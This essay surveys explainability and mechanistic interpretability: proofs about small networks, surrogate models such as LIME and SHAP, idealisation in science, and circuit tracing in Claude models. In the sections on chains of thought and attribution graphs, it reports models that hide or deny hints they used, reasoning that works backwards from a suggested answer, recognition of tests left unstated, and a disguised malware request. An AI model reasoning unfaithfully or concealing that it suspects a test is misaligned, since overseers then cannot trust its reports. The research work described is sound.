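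Across all the proofs, those with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to use fewer operations, and Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide understanding. Three things weaken this evidence. Of the 102 proof strategies they tried, 100 are variants of the sub-cubic one. The proof in the last row of the table has fewer unexplained dimensions than the one above it but uses more operations. Unexplained dimensions count what a proof has to go through case by case, which also makes a proof long, so some of the correlation comes from how the measure is defined.

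The point where the researchers got stuck is a better sign that they had learned something. They never found a way to check the copying part with less computation than multiplying out its weights in full, and they attributed this partly to not understanding how the network does its copying. Someone who thought "it attends to the largest number and copies it" was a complete explanation would probably not have noticed this gap.

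### Why small errors ruin the guarantee

The table also shows that the shorter proofs guarantee less. The description in terms of attention and copying is close to what the network does internally, but it always leaves small remainders, and in a proof each remainder has to count as if it did as much damage as possible.

Suppose a network's right answer leads its nearest rival by 20 points, and 10,000 unexplained influences each raise or lower that lead by 0.01. If their signs are random, the influences mostly cancel and typically shift the lead by about 1 point. If they all had the same sign, they would shift it by 100. Someone who doesn't know why they cancel has to allow for a shift of 100, and so can't guarantee the answer, even though the network is almost never wrong.

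This happened with attention. In the trained networks, one pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the others adds little error. But the network computes attention by multiplying several tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

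If they are right, a weak guarantee doesn't always mean that the explanation is bad, though it is still informative. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention was closer to the single pattern, meaning the explanation matched their internal steps more closely. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behavior. That could give more realistic figures for large networks, but the result would no longer be a proof.

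### From known mechanisms to new ones

Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insights. They had found the mechanism by ordinary inspection before they proved anything. Two later projects did better in this respect.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross, in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible reorderings, the network has to return the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Earlier researchers had given rival explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues found structure that those explanations had missed, and turned their own explanation into a proof of the network's accuracy that takes about a third of the time of checking every pair by brute force. The proof guaranteed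 at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while the earlier explanations by themselves gave no useful guarantee.

So a proof can help decide between explanations that sound equally plausible. A failed proof is less informative. For the other 55% of networks, the mechanism may be different, or it may be the same and the allowance for errors too pessimistic. The saving is also modest compared with the factor of four million for the cubic proof, partly because there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 inputs, so brute force takes little compute to begin with.

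In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Gross studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Others had already explained much of what these networks do, but not how one layer of neurons works, so its behavior had to be checked case by case. To shorten the proof, Yip and colleagues had to work out what that layer computes. They discovered that its neurons together estimate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle.

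### What the reader of a short proof receives

All these researchers wrote the proofs, but a reader who only checks a proof may learn very little from it. The clearest example is the zero-knowledge proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced to cryptography in 1985. It convinces someone that a statement is true without giving them any other information.

One of the best-known examples is about colouring maps. Some maps need only three colours, but it can be very hard to find out whether a large map is one of them. Suppose Anna has found a way to colour such a map and wants to convince Ben without showing it to him. She swaps the three colours around at random, so that all the red regions might become blue, and covers every region with a card. Ben points to any border, and Anna uncovers the regions on either side, which have different colours. She covers them,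 swaps the colours at random again, and lets Ben choose another border.

If Anna had no correct colouring, at least one border would reveal this in every round. With 100 borders, Ben would have at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding it each time, so the chance that she would go undetected for 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Ben can make this as small as he likes by running more rounds. But in each round he sees only two different colours picked at random, which he could have picked himself. He ends up almost certain that three colours are enough, with no idea how to colour the map or why it is possible.

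Anna and Ben's exchange is long, but cryptographers can now compress proofs of this general kind into a single message of a few hundred bytes, even when the underlying calculation is enormous. They have applied the technique to neural networks. A hospital could use it to prove to a patient that its network classed her scan as "dense" without revealing any of the weights, and her phone could check the proof in a moment. This proof would be far shorter than the trace, but she would understand the result no better than if the hospital had simply told her.

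Strictly speaking, these aren't proofs, because they leave a tiny chance of error and usually assume that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems quickly. But that doesn't support the idea that short proofs give understanding, because even with no chance of error, the patient would still know nothing about how the network reached its result.

The same technique shows that a short proof doesn't require understanding either. An engineer could run one of the 151 networks on all 16.8 million inputs and compress the record into a cryptographic message that certifies its exact accuracy. The message would be shorter than any of the proofs in the table and would give a stronger guarantee than any except brute force, yet the engineer might not know what attention is. Gross and colleagues avoid this problem because they count the operations needed to calculate the guarantee, not the length of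 the message. Producing the message takes more operations than brute force, so by their measure it isn't a short proof.

Proving something about all the inputs without checking each one does seem to require understanding, because one has to know why most of them can safely be skipped. In the sub-cubic proof, that knowledge is in the general theorem and in the researchers' reasons for expecting it to suit these networks. A reader who wants to understand the networks should study the theorem and those reasons, and can leave the two million operations to a computer.

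## Can a simplified account that is partly false give understanding?

Any account of a large neural network that people can follow has to leave something out or misstate something, because a complete account would be as hard to follow as the network itself. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* discusses this problem as the "factivity dilemma", drawing on Beisbart and Räz. Factivity is the requirement that an explanation, or the content of someone's understanding, be true. Designers face the dilemma too. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on software for spotting fake reviews, contrasts faithful accounts "that no one can use" with readable stories "weakly tethered to what the model in fact did".

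A simplified account can leave things out and still be true. When the fire alarm receives 3 and 7, the statement "the second reading was 7 and the first was no higher" is true, though it omits nearly everything in the trace. But many short accounts of large networks come from a surrogate model, a simpler model built to approximate the network's outputs, and statements that are true of the surrogate are often false of the network.

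### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. If it matches the model's outputs in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and someone who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

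She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for people to read. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these, about three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one mistake. Yet three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests just as accurately.

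Rudin's advice seems sound where a readable model does equally well. She had not yet found a high-stakes decision that needed a black box, though she accepts that deep networks have large advantages with images. But nobody has a model made of a few readable rules that can replace a chatbot.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to accounts meant to reproduce the whole model. The rule "It returns the higher reading" matches all the fire alarm's outputs, and Rudin could fairly reply that we should keep the rule and throw away the network. But an explanation of a single output can be entirely true without replacing the network, as the explanation for 3 and 7 shows.

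### Why science tolerates falsehoods

Hempel required the explanans to be true, with good reason. If my house burned down because of faulty wiring and I blame vandals, I don't understand why it burned down. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, takes this example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard and answers it with another, in which an engineer uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

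The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. Its derivation assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. The van der Waals equation allows for both effects. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C, the two equations give:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.00 atmospheres | 0.997 atmospheres |
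| 0.5 litres | 49 atmospheres | 39 atmospheres |

In the large vessel, the false assumptions change the result by less than half a percent. In the small one, the molecules are so close together that ignoring their attraction gives a badly wrong pressure.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls false assumptions that help us understand something "felicitous falsehoods". In her view, a model can give understanding if it is "true enough" for the purpose. It may be approximately true, or false only in ways or cases that don't matter to us. A review of her book *True Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions astronomers who treat planets as points when they calculate orbits. Someone planning to land on a planet couldn't treat it as a point.

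Other philosophers try to keep factivity. Strevens holds that the assumption about attraction conveys the truth that attraction makes no difference to the pressure here. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, replies that idealisations help *because* they are false. To explain cooperation between animals, for example, biologists may assume that behaviours spread in proportion to their success, ignoring how genes are inherited. Including the genetics would make the account more accurate but hide the general pattern.

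Potochnik also notes that both sides value idealisations and think understanding requires some kind of accuracy. She distinguishes the false assumption that molecules don't attract each other from the gas law it leads to, which should be approximately true of the gases it explains. A surrogate model may therefore misdescribe how a network works and still be useful, as long as people's conclusions from it are close enough to the truth.

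### A surrogate for the fire alarm

Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that surrogate models work like idealised scientific models. His main example is LIME, a popular method that explains one output by fitting a simple formula to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. We can try the idea on the fire alarm, which returns the larger of its two readings, when x₁ = 9 and x₂ = −2.

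First we change the readings slightly and run the network again. For 8 and −2 it returns 8, and for 10 and −2 it returns 10. For 9 and −3, or 9 and −1, it still returns 9. Then we look for the formula of the form ax₁ + bx₂ + c that fits these results best. The fit is perfect with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, so the surrogate is:

y = x₁

The surrogate matches the network's outputs near this input but not its internal steps, which involve three hidden neurons. It still shows that small changes to the second reading make no difference to the output, which was hard to see from the trace.

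Larger changes are another matter:

| Readings | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and −2 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 and 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 and 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 9 and 60 | 60 | 9 |
| −5 and −2 | −2 | −5 |

The surrogate is exactly right whenever the first reading is at least as high as the second. Otherwise it is too low by the difference between them. If a fire breaks out next to the second sensor, the network returns 60 and the surrogate still gives 9.

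Fitting the formula to a wider range doesn't solve this. If both readings vary evenly and independently between 0 and 60, the best fit is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 10. This formula correctly gives both sensors equal weight, but its output is right only when the readings differ by 20. For 60 and 0 it gives 40.

### Harmless and misleading distortions

Fleisher names three benefits of idealisation that LIME shares. It makes the model simple enough to follow, shows what makes no difference (as the zero for x₂ does here), and directs attention to the pattern the user cares about. A loan applicant, for instance, usually wants to know about small changes to their income, because those are the changes they could make.

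He also gives a case in which LIME found a real fault. A network that distinguished wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background. A developer who learns this can predict that the network will mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf, even though LIME's surrogate model misdescribes how the network processes the picture.

But physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, and our surrogate doesn't include the range in which its zero holds. According to Fleisher, LIME warns its user if it can't find a reasonably good fit. The fit is perfect near 9 and −2, so LIME would give no warning. The zero is a harmless simplification for someone asking about small changes, but someone asking about a fire would be dangerously misled.

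Sullivan (2024) makes a similar distinction in *SIDEs*, using a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and they later removed the assumption. Sullivan applies Strevens's view that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference. She finds that failures by this standard are common among the leading methods for explaining networks.

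Strevens's rule may be too strict, though. Fleisher describes a model of vampire bats that share blood with others who failed to feed. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how behaviour evolves, but the model leaves them out to show how sharing is beneficial in the long run. We can still use it to work out what would happen to sharing if the bats never returned favours, but not to predict how chance affects a colony of twenty bats.

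### Páez's proposal

Páez denies that neural networks have true explanations in the traditional sense and proposes that developers aim for understanding instead. He compares a surrogate to an underground railway map, which distorts distances and tunnel routes but has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. A passenger can use the map to work out where to change trains, but not to judge whether walking would be quicker.

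Páez requires a surrogate to be as faithful as possible to the original model, with its limits fully disclosed. In his later work, he treats successful use as the sign of understanding and says that a surrogate should be "causal enough" for its user. A doctor may need only a few variables, while a scientist needs a detailed account of the causes.

Páez prefers surrogates for the whole model to explanations of single outputs. A decision tree, for example, lets the user follow other branches to see what different inputs would have produced. For the fire alarm, the tree only needs to ask whether the first reading is higher. If it is, the output is the first reading, and if not, it is the second. This tree is right for every input, but it shows only that a good simplification exists for a very simple network. With a large network, a tree small enough to read may be wrong in the cases that matter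 to the user.

### Satisfying accounts that are wrong

Critics of surrogates worry that readers can't tell a useful simplification from a false story. Fleisher quotes Boris Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding". *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that convincing but badly chosen explanations can lead people to follow flawed outputs, even to their own harm. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to trust explanations too much, so they can be deceived by explanations that follow all the accepted advice on how to explain well.

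COMPAS shows how a surrogate can mislead even when it predicts well. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the program's scores. The formula depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS also depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with those factors.

Suppose a score depends only on age, dropping steeply between 18 and 25 and slowly after that. A linear formula can't follow this curve and gives the youngest people scores that are too low. If one racial group in the data includes more very young people, the formula can fit better by adding points for belonging to that group. It may then predict the scores quite well while attributing an effect of age to race.

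The formula could still correctly show whether one group gets higher scores on average, but be wrong about whether a particular defendant's score would change if the program had a different race on file. Since COMPAS is secret, outsiders can't simply change that entry and run the program again.

### What attribution scores leave open

Feature attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, give each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. SHAP compares the input with a baseline and divides the difference in output among the features. It switches the features from their baseline values to their actual ones, one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. In practice it uses many baseline examples, but one is enough to show how it works.

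Suppose the baseline for the fire alarm is a warm room in which both sensors read 20. The actual readings are 9 and −2, so the output falls from 20 to 9, a change of −11. If we switch the first reading to 9, the output stays at 20 because the second sensor still reads 20. Switching the second reading to −2 then lowers the output to 9. In the other order, the whole fall comes from switching the first reading. Averaged over the two orders, each reading gets half of the −11, or −5.5.

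Near the actual readings of 9 and −2, the output is sensitive only to the first reading, though the equal scores might suggest that it is sensitive to both. A different network, which computes ½x₁ + ¼x₂ + 5, also returns 20 for the baseline and 9 for the actual readings, and both of its scores are also −5.5. But in this second network, raising the second reading by 4 raises the output by 1. Someone who has only the scores can't tell the two networks apart.

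*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. It covers SHAP and any other method whose scores add up to the change in output and which treats features separately when they don't interact. If the network could be any model in a moderately rich class, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing on what-if questions, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. This result concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, including in experiments on eight standard datasets.

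Such mistakes can have practical consequences. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took scores near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on a treatment's measured benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this inference isn't valid in general. They recommend choosing a specific question and running the model many times with changed inputs, which can work better than the more elaborate methods.

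The two scores of −5.5 correctly describe how the change from the baseline divides up. The reader goes wrong by using them to answer a different question, so an account can mislead people even when everything in it is true.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe another way to misread these scores. They found that in 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining a model from a different random start could change which features SHAP ranked as more important. This can happen when two features carry much the same information, such as a loan applicant's income and their debt-to-income ratio. One model may rely more on income and another on the ratio, and both may be equally accurate.

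Each ranking can be accurate for its own model. But an applicant who learns that income was the main reason for the rejection may take this as a fact about their finances, even though their debts would have ranked first for a retrained copy of the same model. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. The average is more stable, but it no longer describes the particular model used to reject the applicant.

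### What language models write about their own reasoning

Many chatbots write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It reads like an explanation, but the network produces it the same way it produces any other text, so we can't assume it matches the internal steps behind the answer.

One way to check is to add a hint to a multiple-choice chemistry question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model then chooses C far more often, the remark has influenced its answer. But if the written reasoning discusses only chemistry, a reader will probably conclude that the model would have chosen C anyway. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that parts of a prompt can systematically influence models that never mention them. Some reasoning models even wrote that they saw no hints in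 the question, although they had demonstrably used one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible if faithfulness means that the written steps help to produce the answer, since a chain can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly. We could test whether the steps help by changing one and seeing whether the answer changes. But this defence doesn't extend to a model that denies having seen the hint.

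Faithfulness may also vary between languages. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it is higher in languages with less text available for training. A check in English may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model does in other languages.

### From the network to the world

Scientists often want to use an account of a network to learn about the phenomenon the network predicts. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly faithful account of a perfectly reliable model doesn't justify claims about how the world is structured. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an account is faithful if it matches the model. Both conditions can hold even if the model doesn't reach its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

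Suppose a network predicts storms perfectly from barometer readings. From a faithful account of the network, we would learn that it relies on the barometer, and we could correctly infer that changing the reading we give it would change the forecast. But we would be wrong to infer that barometer readings cause storms. A more detailed account of the network's internal steps wouldn't explain what causes storms, because it would still be about the network.

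Oh and Jin allow that such an account can suggest a hypothesis, if other evidence supports it. A meteorologist who already knows about air pressure could use the network's reliance on the barometer as a reason to look at how pressure changes before storms. The explanation of the storms would then come from that investigation.

### Which falsehoods are acceptable?

These cases suggest that a partly false account is acceptable if it gives the right answers to the what-if questions its user needs answered. On a cold day, a caretaker who wants to know whether a slight draught at the second sensor affects the alarm can safely use y = x₁. A fire inspector can't, because they need to know what happens when that sensor gets hot.

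An account can pass the test without matching the network's internal steps. But an engineer who wants to know what would happen if the neuron h₃ failed needs an account that does match them. "It returns the higher reading" wouldn't help the engineer, although it is right about every output. Passing the test also isn't enough for understanding, since de Regt and Dieks's oracle would pass it too.

Measuring how often a surrogate agrees with the network is a poor substitute for this test. If the first sensor is in a heated hall and the second is in an unheated porch, y = x₁ might be right every day for years and wrong only during a fire in the porch. Anyone who can run the network can check for such errors by choosing inputs that match the user's questions, including rare ones, and comparing the surrogate's outputs with the network's.

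Users don't always know in advance which questions will matter. This is a good reason for surrogates to state their limits, as Páez demands. For the fire alarm, one added clause is enough: the output equals the first reading as long as the second is no higher.

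## How well do the mechanisms found inside neural networks explain them?

Mechanistic interpretability aims for a description of a network that is short enough to reason with but still includes some of its internal steps. A trace records every step and is usually far too long to reason with, while a summary such as "it returns the higher reading" leaves them all out.

Researchers in this field look for *features*, the internal variables that matter to a network's calculation. In the fire alarm, h₁ is a feature because it holds how much the first reading exceeds the second. In larger networks, a feature may be a pattern across many neurons. A *circuit* is a set of features and the computations that link them.

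People easily see meaning in patterns that have none, so researchers need a way to check a proposed feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a pattern of activations seems to represent snow in a network that classifies photographs. First, we should be able to tell from the pattern whether a photograph contains snow. Second, the network should do worse at its task if we remove this information. Third, if we copy the pattern from a snowy photograph into the run for a snowless one, the network should respond as if there were snow. The last two tests are interventions, and a pattern that merely correlated with snow would fail them.

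### Adding by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained a small transformer that had learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours. For this network 100 + 40 is 27, because 140 − 113 = 27. The researchers showed it only 30% of the possible pairs during training, but it learned to add the others too. They found that it works in three steps:

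1. It places each number on a circle. If each hour is 1/113 of a full turn, or about 3.19°, then 100 is at 318.6° and 40 is at 127.4°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. It adds the angles. Since it has only cosines and sines, it uses the rule cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and a similar rule for the sine. Here the first rule gives (0.750 × −0.608) − (−0.662 × 0.794), or about 0.07. This is the cosine of 86.0°, which is where 318.6° + 127.4° ends up after a full turn.
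3. It gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the total. The number 27 is at 86.0°, so the difference is 0° and the score is 1, the highest possible.

With only one circle, 27 would score 1 and 28 would score 0.998, so a tiny error could make 28 win. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which each hour is a turn 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. On the last of these, 27 and 28 are 166° apart. If all five circles counted equally, 27 would score 5 in total and 28 would score about −2.

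Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing circles from the calculation, one at a time. Of the 56 possible circles of this kind, removing any of the five in the account made the predictions worse, while removing any of the other 51 did not.

The account covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers, and we can use it to answer what-if questions about the inside of the network. For example, if we moved the first number one hour further round on every circle, the answer should go up by 1. The account also helped to explain why the network, having memorized its training pairs early on, suddenly became good at the others much later. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles had been developing gradually for a long time before this jump. They did not fully explain how a layer of simple neurons multiplies cosines and sines, but Yip and colleagues later worked this out for similar networks.

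### Same answers, different steps

Another network could give the same answers by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks of nearly the same design take the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. The pairs 10 and 30, and 15 and 25, both have midpoints in the direction of 20, which corresponds to a total of 40. The method works badly on a circle where the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is close to the centre and has no clear direction. This is another reason these networks need several circles.

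If we used the first method to explain one of these networks, our explanation would predict the network's answers correctly but describe steps it doesn't take. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match in outputs *behavioural faithfulness* and a match in internal steps *explanatory faithfulness*. They measure explanatory faithfulness by how closely the activations an explanation predicts at each layer match the network's.

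They also define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on its explanations. An explanation must be *model-level*, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not a larger system such as a chatbot, which also includes, for example, the random choice of the next word. It must be *ontic*, meaning that it refers to real things. "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" describes a causal process but fails this condition because there is no aether. The explanation must be *causal-mechanistic*, with no gaps between cause and effect. "The rod got longer because all metals expand when heated" would count as an explanation for Hempel, but to meet this condition it would have to describe how heated atoms vibrate more and move further apart. The explanation must also be *falsifiable*, meaning that it makes predictions we can test.

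None of these conditions involves a reader, so the trace meets them all. It is about the network, refers to real weights and activations, leaves no gaps and can be checked. It is also perfectly faithful to the internal steps. The definition therefore can't explain why Nanda and colleagues' three steps are better than a list of every multiplication.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the *best* explanation of a network depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals. Somebody who has never learned about cosines would need a different account of the clock algorithm for modular addition, and a rough account may be enough to steer a model but not to guarantee that it is safe. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision".

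This is consistent, but it means the ontic definition can rule out only false accounts of a network, not true ones that people can't understand. Even the search for features depends partly on researchers' assumptions. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool, splits activations into features on the assumption that only a few features are active at once and that they add up. Whether a proposed feature passes Harding's tests is a fact about the network, but researchers have to propose the feature first.

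### Tracing a language model's steps

The clock network is tiny and has one task. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for much larger networks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method in detail, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model.

Neurons in language models often seemed to have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. For Haiku they used 30 million of these units, called features, with an average of about 235 active per token. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, in which arrows show how strongly each active feature influences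 other features and the output. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so they kept only the most influential parts and grouped similar features by hand.

When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised a link between the two cities, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital. The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin", and Dallas also links directly to Austin.

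To test the longer route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". The network behaved as if Dallas were in California, so these features pass the third of Harding's tests. Someone who knows this circuit can predict the effects of other swaps, which they couldn't do from a record of the original run.

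The method also showed that Haiku sometimes plans ahead. When the first line of a rhyming couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features changed how the line ended. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

In another case, Haiku's chain of thought misrepresented how it reached its answer. The model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the prompt mentioned that a person had worked out the answer as 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Someone reading only the written steps could have suspected that the model had worked backwards, but could not have confirmed it.

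### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in those examples they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Transformers use attention to move information from one word to another, and some of the failures occur because the graphs don't explain how attention selects those words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a model will probably continue with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not that attention selected the earlier one because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku had to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph showed how it produced the letter of the right option but not how it identified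 1945 as the right year.

The features also miss some of what the neurons do. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on words that the original predicted correctly but without much confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's only half the time. When they study a single prompt, they therefore add corrections that make up the difference. These appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. In the graph for one request to write malware, disguised with odd capitals and misspellings, almost everything at the disguised words was an error node.

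With the corrections, the replacement model reproduces all of the original model's activations on that prompt exactly. But it may reach them by different routes, because the corrections are fixed and would not adjust if something else changed. Matching activations on the inputs we have is therefore not enough to make the replacement a faithful explanation. We also have to change something in both models and compare the effects. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably in later layers.

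A more readable explanation can also be less faithful to the model. When a model completed the pattern "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …", one version of the method showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through several layers. The version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer shortens the graph by combining repeated steps like these into one. If the original model does go back and forth between the city and the country, the shorter graph doesn't show this.

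### Reading activations and neurons in 2026

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attempt to turn a language model's activations directly into English. The method starts with two copies of the model. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

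Anthropic used this method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its answer, and the researchers confirmed such findings by other methods. Confirmation matters because the training rewards accurate rebuilding, whether or not the descriptions are accurate. For example, when an activation indicates that the user is a nurse, the first copy could always write about ships, and the second could learn to take ships as a sign of nurses. The rebuilding would then succeed even though the description was wrong. In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. The descriptions still cover only the information present at one point in the network, not the computations that put it there.

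Other researchers think no translation is necessary, because ordinary neurons are already readable. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic rated how interpretable a small language model's neurons were in 2023, on a scale from 0 to 14, the median score was 0. In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, by contrast, roughly 90% of what he examined at the level of neurons had one main function, and another 7% had two related functions. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things turn out to have started with one thing and extended to others connected to it. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

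Cammarata stresses that his percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single job. But if he is broadly right, researchers can study the network itself instead of a replacement that might work differently. A related study by his company, Goodfire, also suggests this. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to both, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The model's predictions on any one input therefore depend mostly on a few strong activations. Labels for neurons are only a start, though, just as the clock network's circles would not have explained its answers without the rule for adding angles.

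### When two explanations fit

Researchers sometimes find more than one mechanism for the same task. Wu and colleagues studied the task of combining two reorderings of five objects, for which there were already two rival accounts. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the idea of rotations, proposing that the network represents each reordering as a grid of numbers, multiplies the two grids and picks the reordering that best fits the result. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that neurons instead track simpler facts about where objects go. For example, if the first reordering moves an object from place 2 to place 4, and the second moves whatever is in place 4 to place 1, then the combination moves the object from place 2 to place 1. Enough facts like this determine the answer.

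Both accounts seemed to be valid explanations, but the mechanisms they propose are incompatible, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether conflicting explanations are rare, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour alone, and a single part often had several interpretations. When the researchers instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found that several algorithms fitted, and that one algorithm could fit in several places. All of these explanations passed the usual tests.

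The usual test of whether a network carries out an algorithm is *causal abstraction*. We match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations, then change the variable and the matching activations in the same way. If the algorithm and the network always give the same output afterwards, the network passes. This seems demanding, since the outputs must match under interventions as well as in normal operation.

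But the result depends on how freely we may match variables to activations. Suppose a layer of the fire alarm only stores the two readings, 3 and 7. If we may calculate the larger number ourselves and call it "the layer's value for the higher reading", we can claim that the layer found the maximum, even though we calculated it. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Under reasonable assumptions, any network counts as carrying out any algorithm if the matching can be as complicated as we like. They even obtained a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and a network with random weights that couldn't do the task.

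Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only simple matchings, such as those in which each feature is a fixed direction in the activations. This restriction is sensible, but causal abstraction alone doesn't justify it. It also depends on a belief about how networks store information, which needs its own evidence.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take further criteria for choosing between explanations from the philosophy of science. They prefer explanations that are simple, connect many observations, and correctly predict results that weren't known when the explanation was proposed. They also want explanations to be *hard to vary*, meaning that small changes would make them fit the data worse or make them more complicated without a matching benefit. An account of the clock network that needs a special exception for every tenth pair does badly on all of these criteria.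 They find that current methods often neglect simplicity and unification. But simplicity can be measured in several ways, which can rank the same explanations differently.

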